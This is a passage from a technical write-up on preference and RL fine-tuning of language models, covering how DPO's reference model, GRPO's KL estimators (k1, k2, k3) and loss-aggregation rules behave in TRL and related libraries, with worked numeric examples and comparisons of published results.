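The reference model contributes one number per pair to the DPO loss, so a different reference model shifts h, the gap between the two log-ratios, by a fixed amount for each pair. With the wrong reference model, the code still runs and the loss still falls.

### The model that the code loads

Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the responses as the reference model. If that model is unavailable, they recommend fitting a model to the preferred responses, which should reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the unknown source of the data.

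TRL lets the user pass a reference model. If none is passed, according to Hugging Face, the trainer uses the initial policy, meaning the model before DPO training. This matches the paper when training starts from the SFT model that generated the responses in the dataset. It doesn't match the paper in TRL's quick-start example, which trains Qwen3-0.6B on the UltraFeedback dataset without specifying a reference. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, before Qwen3, so Qwen3 can't have written its responses. In that case, the paper's procedure starts by fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses. Users can add this step, so leaving it out is a default rather than a discrepancy, but anyone who copies the example will skip it.

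The same default can change the reference by accident. If someone starts a new run from a half-trained DPO model and passes no reference, that model becomes the reference. Every h goes back to zero, and the policy can drift just as far from the new reference.

#### Adapters

Many people train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights frozen. The code can then switch the adapter off for one pass to get a reference, without keeping a second copy of the model. If the adapter is new and of the usual kind (LoRA), this gives exactly the initial policy, because the adapter has no effect until training changes it. But if the adapter already holds the results of supervised fine-tuning, switching it off gives the base model from before that fine-tuning.

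If SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 30 and that of the rejected one by 20, then using the base model as the reference makes h start at 10 instead of 0. At β = 0.1, the loss on this pair starts at about 0.313 instead of 0.693, and the pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to about 0.27. The optimum also changes to the base model reweighted by reward, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards a model that had no instruction training.

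Hugging Face's documentation gives the initial policy as the default reference, both for training a new adapter and for continuing to train an existing one. It doesn't explain how the trainer recovers that policy once training has changed the adapter's weights. The method may differ between versions, so an auditor has to read the code that ran.

#### Stored log-probabilities and dropout

A frozen reference model gives a response the same log-probability every time, so the code can compute the log-probabilities once, before training, and then free the memory the model used. TRL offers this as an option, off by default, and doesn't support it for streaming datasets or for runs that update the reference. The stored values must come from the same tokens that the policy sees. If a programmer reuses them after changing the chat template or the length limit, the code will compare the two models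 on different text.

TRL disables dropout by default in both the policy and the reference model. If someone turns it back on and it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each summed log-probability, h starts with a standard deviation of 4 instead of at exactly 0, because DPO uses four log-probabilities per pair. The average starting loss at β = 0.1 is then about 0.71. If the code recomputes the reference log-probabilities at every step, their noise changes each time. If it computed them once with dropout on and stored them, the reference's random error for each pair stays the same for the whole run. Like a wrong adapter setting, the dropout noise shows up in the loss before the first update.

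### What a different reference does to the trained model

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much the choice of reference model matters. They used DPO to train two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one based on Mistral and one (Tulu 2) based on Llama 2, on the 64,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. They scored the results on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

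With each model as its own reference, the best β was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects used for both. Lowering β further to 0.005 cut the Mistral score from 16.25 to 12.36 and made the Tulu model degenerate. A weaker constraint also made answers longer. The end-of-sequence token lost more probability than any other common token, and the best Mistral model wrote answers about 75% longer than the SFT model's. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference from the loss, the best score was 12.84 and the answers were more than three times as long as the SFT model's. So someone trying to explain a DPO model's long answers should check the reference and β as well as how the loss handles length.

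They then kept the policy and swapped in two stronger models as the reference.

| Reference model | Mistral, β = 0.1 | Mistral, best β | Tulu, β = 0.1 | Tulu, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own SFT model | 14.03 | 16.25 | 9.38 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 19.58 | 20.25 | degenerate | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10.99 | 15.37 | 10.31 | 11.17 |

At β = 0.1, the Mistral scores ranged from 10.99 to 19.58 when only the reference model changed, a difference of 8.59 points. DPO with the ordinary reference raised the SFT model's score from 7.57 to 14.03, a gain of 6.46 points. The choice of reference can therefore affect the score more than the decision to use DPO.

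Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar to the model in training. The Mistral result supports this, since the policy and the better reference share a base model. The Tulu result is weaker evidence. Llama 3 and Llama 2 use different tokenizers, and the gain over Tulu's own SFT model is 0.71 points, with no error bars. β was also chosen on the same benchmark.

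Some of the Mistral gain may also have little to do with preferences. When β is large, reward hardly changes the optimal policy, so the loss mostly trains the policy to match the reference's relative probabilities. At β = 10, the Mistral model still scored 18.74, close to the reference's 20.55, which looks a lot like imitation of a stronger model.

A preliminary experiment in *sDPO* (2024) fits the same pattern. For two Mistral-based policy models, a 7-billion-parameter reference model already trained with DPO gave better results than a much more capable 70-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes this to the smaller reference model's earlier alignment training, but that model was also closer in size to the policy models, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

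### Updating the reference during DPO

In these experiments the reference stayed fixed. Gorbatovski et al. (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, deliberately update it, using a method they call TR-DPO. They observe that DPO tends to lower the probability of both responses, which leaves more probability for texts outside the dataset. As h grows, the DPO loss flattens, which they suspect makes this trend hard to reverse. Moving the reference closer to the policy brings h back towards zero, where the loss is steeper.

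They test two kinds of update. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update mixes the two models' weights at every step:

```
hard, every τ steps:   π_ref ← π
soft, every step:      π_ref ← α·π + (1 − α)·π_ref
```

The soft update formula shows probabilities, but the text makes clear that the method averages parameters. A programmer who followed the formula literally would build a different model.

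Repeatedly updating the reference model weakens the constraint. If training reached its optimum before each hard update, the first optimum would be proportional to π_ref·exp(r(x,y)/β). Each later round would multiply this by exp(r(x,y)/β) again, so after K rounds the policy would be the one that ordinary DPO reaches with β/K. Soft updates with α = 0.6 go further, because the reference then trails the policy by less than one step's worth of change. For the whole run, h should stay close to zero, the loss close to 0.693, and the weight of every pair at about one half. Rafailov and colleagues warn that a version of DPO without the changing weights can make a model degenerate, so it is surprising that this setting works.

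Updating the reference model during training, as TR-DPO does, seems to help in some settings but not others. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes, first fine-tuning them on the preferred texts as the DPO paper prescribes. They then used GPT-4 to compare 500 answers from each TR-DPO model with those of ordinary DPO. On a dialogue dataset, the smallest model with soft updates won 42.4% of comparisons and lost 32.4%, while the middle-sized one won 35.0% and lost 40.6%. On summarisation, the middle-sized model with hard updates every 512 steps won 49.4% and lost 41.0%, but the largest model lost slightly more often than it won with either kind of update.

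The results for Llama 3 8B look much stronger. When training from the base version, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose from 18.2 with DPO to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones. IPO scores rose from 14.4 to 29.5 with soft updates. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO and IPO baselines from the SimPO paper instead of training them. They replicated its set-up, but the measured gains still include the effect of any differences between the two codebases. For IPO, one possible difference is whether the log-probabilities were summed or averaged, which could matter as much as the reference.

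If TR-DPO does improve on DPO, the obvious explanation is a lower β. To test this, the TR-DPO paper varies β for the smallest Pythia model and plots answer quality against KL divergence from the SFT model. Where the divergence was large, TR-DPO gave better answers than DPO at the same divergence. The two methods may share an optimum in theory, but training stops well short of it, and the path training takes seems to affect the result.

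TRL can also update the reference model, a feature Hugging Face credits to TR-DPO. It is off by default. When it is on, the defaults are α = 0.6 and an interval of 512 steps, so the trainer mixes 60% of the policy into the reference every 512 steps. The TR-DPO paper prefers α = 0.6 for a method that mixes at every step, and 512 steps for a different method that copies the whole policy at intervals. The user has to set the interval to 1 to reproduce the first method, or α to 1 to reproduce the second. A short run may never update the reference, since one pass over 64,000 pairs with a batch size of 128 takes only 500 steps.

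### The reference model in GRPO

GRPO uses up to three versions of one model: the current policy, the old policy that sampled the rollouts, and the reference model in the KL penalty. The last two are easy to confuse. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's GRPO code, explains clipping in terms of deviations from the "reference policy", but the ratio in the formula compares the current policy with the old one. The old policy changes during training, so clipping limits each update but not the total drift.

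The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* also updates the reference, copying the current policy into it at the start of each outer-loop iteration. The reference appears in the objective only as π_ref, so a programmer working from the equation alone would probably keep the SFT model throughout. That would constrain the policy more tightly than the published algorithm does, for the same reason that updating the reference weakens the effect of β in DPO.

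By default, TRL sets β to 0 for GRPO, which removes the KL penalty, so the trainer doesn't load a reference model. Hugging Face explains in the documentation that several recent studies, including one on the Open-Reasoner-Zero system, found that GRPO doesn't need the penalty, and that leaving it out has become common practice. The default also saves the memory that a second model would take. However, TRL logs the KL divergence only when β is above zero, so a default run leaves auditors no record of how far the policy drifted.

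The evidence for this default comes mostly from reasoning tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later DeepSeek model, a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics, but the best strength varies between domains. The policy has less opportunity to exploit a flawed score in mathematics, where answers can be checked against the right one, than it has with a learned reward model. The cited studies didn't test the risk of using the default of 0 with a learned reward model.

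### Three estimates of the KL divergence

If β is above zero, the code has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Let r be π_ref/π, the probability of a sampled token under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy (this r is unrelated to the reward). Three estimators are in common use, under names that come from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman:

```
k1 = −log r
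k2 = ½ · (log r)²
k3 = r − log r − 1
```

k1 is the token's log-ratio, and its average over samples from the policy is the KL divergence by definition. It is noisy, however, and often negative, although the divergence itself never is. k3 adds r − 1, which averages to zero because the reference's probabilities add up to 1. The result has the same average as k1, is never negative and usually varies less. k2 has a slightly wrong average but is accurate when the two models are close. *DeepSeekMath* uses k3, and so does TRL.

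An accurate estimate can still train the model in the wrong direction. The divergence depends on the policy in two ways, through the log-ratio of each token and through which tokens the policy samples. Its gradient has a term for each:

```
∇ E[k]  =  E[ ∇k ]  +  E[ k · ∇log π ]
```

When a programmer puts k into the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term, since the software treats the sampled tokens as fixed data. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what is left for each estimator:

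- For k1, ∇k is ∇log π, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise and no restraint.
- For k2, it is log(π/π_ref)·∇log π, whose average is the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), as intended.
- For k3, it is (1 − r)·∇log π, whose average is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), a different divergence.

Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. The policy computes its probabilities from one score, or logit, per token. Raising the first logit changes log π by 0.1 per unit for the first token and by −0.9 for the second. The ratio r is 0.556 for the first token and 5 for the second, so the average gradient of k3 is 0.9 × 0.444 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−4) × (−0.9) = 0.4.

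| Estimator | First token | Second token | Average value | Average gradient, first logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.4 |

The true divergence is 0.368 and its gradient is 0.198. Only k2 gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, but its value is wrong, so an auditor who checked only the logged KL values would reject it in favour of k1 or k3, which match the true divergence.

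The error in k3 grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. If the policy's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the intended gradient is 0.097 and k3 gives 0.1, a negligible difference. At 0.999 and 0.001, the intended gradient is 0.007 and k3 gives 0.499. Almost all of that comes from the second token, which has r = 500 but is sampled only about once in a thousand tries, so training usually goes through many small updates before a very large one.

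k3 also leads to a different final policy. Tang and Munos show that the optimum changes from π_ref·exp(R/β)/Z, where R is the reward, to β·π_ref/(λ − R), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference is undecided between them. With β at 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, the intended optimum gives the wrong answer about one chance in 70 billion. The k3 optimum gives it about 2%. GRPO also rescales rewards, so these figures won't carry over exactly, but k3 should keep more of the reference model's variety than the formula in the paper suggests.

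The term "reverse KL" in a paper or configuration file doesn't identify which divergence the code uses. Tang and Munos use the term for KL(π_ref‖π), while many other researchers use it for KL(π‖π_ref).

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO-based RLHF avoids the problem by subtracting the penalty from the reward. The code then treats k as a constant and multiplies it by ∇log π, which gives the second term of the gradient. For k1, this is the entire gradient because the first term is zero. GRPO therefore changed the penalty's effect when it moved the penalty from the reward into the loss.

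Another advantage of putting the KL penalty in the reward is that it can account for a token's effect on later tokens. Some openings lead to text to which the policy and the reference model assign very different probabilities, and a penalty in the reward can discourage the early tokens that lead there. A sum of per-token losses omits this effect, so even k2 gives only part of the gradient of the KL for the whole response.

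Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a method close to GRPO, using β values from 0.05 to 1. Their outcomes line up well with the two-token example:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | 0.198 | stable |
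| k1 in loss | 0 | unstable |
| k3 in reward | −0.202 | collapsed |
| k3 in loss | 0.4 | stable |

In the third row, k3 in the reward gives 0.198 − 0.4, which is negative, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse, which happened at every β, to high bias and variance. The example suggests a more specific cause, a penalty that rewards drift once the policy has moved some distance from the reference.

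### DeepSeek-V3.2's correction

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps k3 in the loss but multiplies it by the importance ratio, written here as w = π/π_old. The stated reason is that the samples come from the old policy, so their average needs reweighting. But the correction also changes the gradient when the two policies are identical and w is exactly 1, because w still depends on the current policy:

```
∇(w·k3) = w · ( ∇k3 + k3·∇log π )
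        = w · ( (1 − r) + (r − log r − 1) ) · ∇log π
        = w · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π
```

The product rule gives the missing second term. In the two-token example, this term adds −0.202 to 0.4, giving the intended 0.198. The terms linear in r also cancel, which removes the very large gradients. For the rare token with r = 500, plain k3 multiplies ∇log π by −499, while the corrected version multiplies it by about −6.2. When w is 1, the corrected gradient equals the gradient of k2 for each token.

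The correction works only if the gradient flows through the ratio w. A programmer might reasonably detach w (tell the software to treat it as a constant), or omit it when there is only one update per batch, because it then equals 1. Either change leaves the loss value exactly the same but brings back the gradient of plain k3, so a test that compares two implementations has to compare their gradients to catch it.

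The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report calls the corrected gradient unbiased. This is true for each token given the text before it, but the gradient still omits the effect on later tokens. Shah and colleagues credit the weighting to *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which appeared about seven months before the DeepSeek report. The DeepSeek report says the change makes convergence more stable but gives no figures for this alongside the formula.

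*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes another remedy: computing the divergence at each position exactly, by summing over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the token the policy sampled. In the two-token example, this would give 0.198 every time. It requires both models' full probability distributions at every position, which take far more memory than one number per token.

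### How much the estimator matters in practice

Tang and Munos found little difference in ordinary training between k3 in the loss and the correct gradient. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001 and plotted reward against KL divergence. The two methods produced similar curves, presumably because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. With k1 in the loss, the model reached the same reward only at a larger divergence, as expected if the penalty has no effect.

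They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone, so that the two models started far apart. Using k3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct per-token gradient did reduce it, and the gradient for the whole response reduced it faster. They regard k3 in the loss as a bug, and name TRL and another library, Open Instruct, among the projects it may affect.

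Shah and colleagues report larger effects in ordinary training. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss for both models. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on university-level science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. They also ran k3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient, and this beat k3 in the loss alone. That comparison is more convincing because the estimator stays the same.

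However, at the same β, k3 in the loss can pull much harder than the intended penalty once the policy has moved away from its reference. Shah and colleagues found that a higher β lowered scores for both methods, so k3 might have done worse because it acted like a larger β. If so, tuning β would close some of the gap. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing the methods at equal KL divergence and saw almost no difference, but only for a policy close to its reference. Repeating that comparison with policies that have drifted further would help show whether k3's stronger pull explains the gap.

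When Shah and colleagues trained models asynchronously, with rollouts from a policy several updates old, some runs became unstable without a KL penalty. Adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilised them. In an ordinary run on a code-reasoning task, however, training without the penalty gave the best result. TRL's default KL coefficient of 0 is therefore easier to defend when the rollouts are fresh.

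k3 is less forgiving when the code applies it to whole responses. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which concerns language models that don't write strictly from left to right, k3 made training unstable. With k1 the estimated divergence plunged below zero as the policy drifted, and only k2 stayed smooth. One likely reason is that r for a whole response is a product over its tokens. If the policy lowers a response's log-probability by 20 relative to the reference, r is about 485 million, while k2 is 200.

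A configuration file often shows which version a run used. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three libraries. In VeRL, the user turns on `use_kl_in_reward` and sets the penalty type to "kl". SkyRL has a similar switch and a separate setting for the estimator. In OpenRLHF, the user selects "k1" and must leave `use_kl_loss` off, because turning it on would move the same estimator into the loss, where it has no restraining effect on average.

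## How token losses are combined in PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO compute a loss for each token of every rollout, consisting of the clipped policy term and sometimes a KL penalty. The code then combines these token losses into the single number that the optimiser minimises, a step called loss aggregation. The rule for combining them determines how much each token, response and question counts in the update. The GRPO paper uses one rule, later papers proposed others, and software libraries have applied several of them under the name GRPO.

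### Three aggregation rules

Suppose the policy writes G responses to a question. Response i has |y_i| tokens, and ℓ_it is the loss on its token t. *DeepSeekMath*, the GRPO paper, averages within each response and then over responses. DAPO averages over all tokens at once. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", adds up the token losses and divides by a constant:

```
per-response mean (GRPO):    (1/G) · Σ_i (1/|y_i|) · Σ_t ℓ_it
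all-token mean (DAPO):       (1/Σ_i |y_i|) · Σ_i Σ_t ℓ_it
fixed divisor (Dr. GRPO):    (1/(G·L)) · Σ_i Σ_t ℓ_it
```

L is a length chosen before training, usually the longest response that the policy may write.

Take a group of two responses, a correct one of 100 tokens with an advantage of +1 and an incorrect one of 400 tokens with an advantage of −1. With L = 1,000, the weights are:

| Rule | Each correct token | Each incorrect token | Correct response | Incorrect response |
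|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response mean | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All-token mean | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fixed divisor | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The per-response mean gives the two responses equal weight, so a token in the short response counts four times as much as one in the long response. The other two rules give every token in the group equal weight, so the long response has four times the weight of the short one.

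With the all-token mean, a response's weight still depends on the length of the other responses. If the incorrect response had run to 900 tokens, the correct response's weight would have dropped from 0.2 to 0.1, whereas with the fixed divisor it would have stayed at 0.05. Hugging Face states in one part of the TRL documentation that DAPO's rule reduces length bias without removing it completely, but in the list of settings describes the rule as a way to eliminate the bias. The remaining bias should be small when the code averages over a large batch, because the total length of many responses varies proportionally less than the length of one.

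The fixed divisor also makes the whole gradient smaller. AdamW largely compensates for this by rescaling gradients, but gradient clipping caps the gradient's size before that happens. TRL's default cap is 1, so a run that often hits the cap under one rule may never reach it under another. TRL uses the maximum completion length as L, so doubling that limit halves the gradient even if the responses stay the same.

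The training log can help identify the averaging rule. If the code makes one update per batch of rollouts, every importance ratio is 1 and each token's loss is −A. Without a KL penalty, the per-response mean is then minus the average advantage, which is always zero. Under these conditions, the formula in *DeepSeekMath* produces a loss that stays at zero even while the model improves, which can look like a bug. In the example, the all-token mean gives a loss of 0.6 and the fixed divisor gives 0.15.

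### Why dividing by length may favour long wrong answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a base model, wrote longer responses as training went on. Many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason and to check its own work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that some of the growth may come from dividing each response's loss by its length.

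The argument is easiest to follow from the gradient. To increase the average reward, the policy should move along A·∇log π(y|x), where log π(y|x) is the sum over the response's tokens. The per-response mean divides this by |y|:

```
(1/|y|) · Σ_t A · ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t)  =  (A/|y|) · ∇log π(y|x)
```

Averaging the token losses within each response gives the same update as summing them with the advantage A divided by the response's length, |y|. If A is 1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one, the scaled advantages are 0.01 and −0.01 at 100 tokens, and 0.0025 and −0.0025 at 400. The update therefore favours shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are incorrect.

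These two pressures oppose each other. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so correct and incorrect responses have the same total weight under the per-response mean. The formula therefore predicts that incorrect responses will become longer relative to correct ones, but it doesn't clearly predict that the average length will rise. For that to happen, the policy would probably have to distinguish the questions it is likely to get wrong and write longer responses to them. If every response in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on length, so the pressure has to come from questions that the policy sometimes gets right.

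Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on questions from the MATH dataset. The reward was 1 if a response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared ordinary GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by response length and the division by the group's standard deviation. With both methods, responses became longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer even after the reward gains slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's incorrect responses were also much shorter than the GRPO model's. Liu and colleagues report these results as curves, without exact figures for the difference in length.

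The length argument predicts the difference in incorrect responses. However, Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from the length division. A third run that removed only that division would have helped isolate its effect. Responses also grew longer under Dr. GRPO, which suggests that the growth is partly a consequence of learning to solve the problems.

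Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pre-training. GRPO increased the model's accuracy and response length together, which they warn could be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, after 27 hours of training with Dr. GRPO on eight A100 GPUs. The model had scored 16.7% before training with the same prompt template. This shows that Dr. GRPO can train a good model with little compute, but measuring the benefit of changing the aggregation rule would require the same run with ordinary GRPO.

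#### Later methods

Later methods use different rules. DAPO also objects to the per-response mean, arguing that it penalises long responses too little and so lowers their quality. LUSPO multiplies each response's loss by the response's length, which cancels the division by length in the mean. But SAPO, the Qwen team's proposed smoother alternative to clipping, keeps the per-response mean.

CISPO, a method from the MiniMax-M1 developers, averages the loss over all tokens. According to the TRL 0.26.0 notes in Hugging Face's *Releases*, a later study, ScaleRL, found that CISPO scaled best as training got longer. This only weakly supports averaging over all tokens, because CISPO also changes clipping.

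TRL offers all of these as values of one setting, `loss_type`. A user who switches from the default to "sapo" to try smoother clipping therefore also switches from the all-token mean to the per-response mean. If the new model writes longer answers, either change could be the cause.

### PPO code that divides by length

The GRPO paper includes the division by response length. Liu and colleagues also examined the PPO loss in five open-source projects: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They write that all five divide by response length, although the PPO objective does not, and that this mismatch existed before GRPO was published.

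"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" suggests that the habit of averaging the loss over each response's length may come from pre-training. Programmers pack pre-training text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block divides by a constant and does no harm. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same line of code gives a token more or less weight depending on the length of its response.

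SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both used PPO to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results and reported growing response lengths. Someone who read only the PPO formula, without checking the code, would have ruled out a length bias as the cause.

How serious the mismatch is depends on what the code divides by. The helper function that Liu and colleagues criticise, `masked_mean`, takes an axis as an argument. If the calling code averages along each response, the function divides by that response's length. If it takes one average over everything, the function divides by the total number of tokens, which gives the all-token mean. The table of projects has a single column, "Unbiased?", with a cross in every row, so it doesn't show which kind of average each project uses.

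Whether code matches the published PPO objective also depends on which paper's formula it is compared with. Liu and colleagues write the objective as a sum over a response's tokens. The original 2017 PPO paper defines it as an average over the time steps in a batch, which for a language model means an average over tokens. Code that uses the all-token mean therefore matches the original formula but not Liu and colleagues', while code that uses the per-response mean matches neither.

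The paper's correction replaces the token count in `masked_mean` with a constant, such as the maximum response length. The paper notes that other constants also work but change the size of the gradient.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If a response earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a fraction p of the group is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). It is largest when half the responses are correct and shrinks towards zero when nearly all are correct or nearly all are wrong.

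With 64 responses per question, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the effect is considerable:

| Correct responses | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct response, unscaled | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of 64 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 of 64 | 0.124 | 0.984 | 7.94 |

Scaling doubles the advantages for the balanced question and multiplies those for the hard one by about eight. Advantages for an easy question with a single wrong answer also grow about eightfold. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. The balanced question still has the larger total effect. The absolute values of its advantages add up to about 16 times the hard question's total without scaling, and about four times with it.

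Whether to call this a bias depends on the goal. Without scaling, the update follows the gradient of p, the chance of a correct answer. With scaling and large groups, it follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). Under that objective, raising p from 1% to 4% counts more than three times as much as raising it from 50% to 53%, though both add the same number of correct answers. A developer who cares most about problems the model rarely solves might choose this deliberately, but a reader told only that the algorithm will "maximise the reward" would have no reason to expect it.

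Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues point out that it gives the same advantages as comparing each response's reward with the average of the others, up to a constant factor, which is 63/64 for a group of 64 responses.

Hugging Face warns that without the scaling, the size of the updates depends directly on the raw reward scale and on what is in the batch. A reward model that scores from 0 to 10 would produce much larger advantages than a checker that returns 0 or 1. But scaling within a group can magnify noise. If a reward model gives eight responses nearly identical scores, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into full-sized advantages.

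TRL also offers a compromise that subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every question in the batch then has the same divisor, so the division doesn't change the relative weights of easy and hard questions. Hugging Face takes this option from *Tricks or Traps?*, a study of reinforcement-learning techniques, and describes it as more robust.

With several reward functions, the result also depends on whether the rewards are scaled before or after they are added. By default, TRL adds the rewards and then scales the total. If correctness scores 0 or 1 and style scores 0 to 10, style will probably dominate. An alternative setting scales each reward within the group before adding them.

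#### Getting only half of Dr. GRPO

In TRL, setting `loss_type` to "dr_grpo" changes only the divisor of the loss. The `scale_rewards` setting still defaults to "group", so the code keeps dividing by the group's standard deviation. A user has to change both settings to get the method in the paper, and could easily label a run with only one changed as "Dr. GRPO" in a results table.

verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* attributes the artificially long responses to the way GRPO normalises rewards within a group. Liu and colleagues attribute them to the division by response length, and connect reward normalisation with question difficulty. Someone who read only verl's explanation might turn off reward scaling, leave the length division in place and wrongly conclude that the fix doesn't work.

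### How micro-batches change an average

A whole batch often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the code splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds the gradients before updating the weights. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

Adding the gradients from each micro-batch gives the full-batch gradient when the loss is a sum over tokens. If the loss is a mean, the code must divide each micro-batch's summed loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which it can't calculate from that micro-batch alone. An easy mistake is to average within each micro-batch and then average the results.

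Supervised fine-tuning had this fault for years. Suppose one micro-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 400 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average over all tokens is (200 + 400)/500 = 1.2, but the average of the two averages is 1.5. Tokens in the small micro-batch count 2.5 times as much as they should. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, drew attention to the error in October 2024, and Hugging Face corrected it in its Transformers library that month. The corrected code first counts the tokens in the whole batch, then passes that total to the loss function. According to the release notes collected in Safety's *Trl*, TRL 0.12.0 raised the minimum Transformers version to 4.46 and added this total, `num_items_in_batch`, to the inputs of TRL's own loss computation.

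The same error matters more in GRPO because the policy generates the texts it is trained on, so a length-dependent weight can change how long those texts become. In supervised fine-tuning the texts are fixed, and the error only changes how much the model learns from each one.

In the earlier example, suppose each response is in its own micro-batch. Averaging over the tokens in each micro-batch gives each correct token a weight of 1/100 and each incorrect token 1/400. Averaging over the two micro-batches then halves these to 0.005 and 0.00125. These are the same weights as the per-response mean gives, so the training run follows the rule in *DeepSeekMath* even though the code contains an all-token mean.

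TRL's "bnpo" option divides the summed token losses by the number of completion tokens in each device's batch. Hugging Face notes that this is equivalent to the GRPO loss when the batch size per device is 1, and that results may otherwise vary slightly with that batch size. People training models to write long answers are the most likely to run short of memory and choose a batch size of 1, so GRPO's length bias may return in the runs where it matters most.

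With larger micro-batches, the weights depend on how the responses are grouped. For example, a batch might contain two responses of 100 tokens and two of 400, split into two micro-batches. If each micro-batch has one response of each length, averaging within micro-batches gives the same weights as the all-token mean. If the code groups responses by length, perhaps to reduce padding, all four responses get the same weight, as under the per-response mean.

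#### The same option with and without Liger

TRL's "dapo" option avoids this problem by using the token count for the whole batch. *Fix DAPO token-level loss to use prompt-level aggregation* (matdou, 2026) quotes the relevant code, in which each process adds up the losses of its own completion tokens and divides the sum by the ratio of `num_items_in_batch` to the number of processes.

Dividing the total token count by the number of processes is correct if the software averages gradients across GPUs. With 2,000 tokens on four GPUs, each GPU divides the sum of its token losses by 500, and averaging the four results gives the total loss divided by 2,000.

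Users can also compute the loss with Liger, a set of GPU routines that save memory. *[GRPO] Match the Liger dapo/cispo/vespo normalizer to the non-Liger path* (kashif, 2026) reports that TRL did not pass the batch's token count to Liger. Liger therefore divided by the count for the current micro-batch, and TRL then divided again by the number of accumulation steps. On one GPU with one response per micro-batch, this gives 0.005 and 0.00125 again, so using Liger turned DAPO's rule back into GRPO's. The two versions differ only if the run uses gradient accumulation and the responses vary in length, so a test that lacks either would miss the problem. At the end of May 2026, the correction was still a draft pending a new Liger release.

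### What the "dapo" option averages over

DAPO's formula divides the sum of the token losses in one question's group of responses by the number of tokens in that group, then averages over questions. Hugging Face prints the formula for one group in TRL's documentation, but says the "dapo" setting divides by the number of tokens in the whole accumulated batch.

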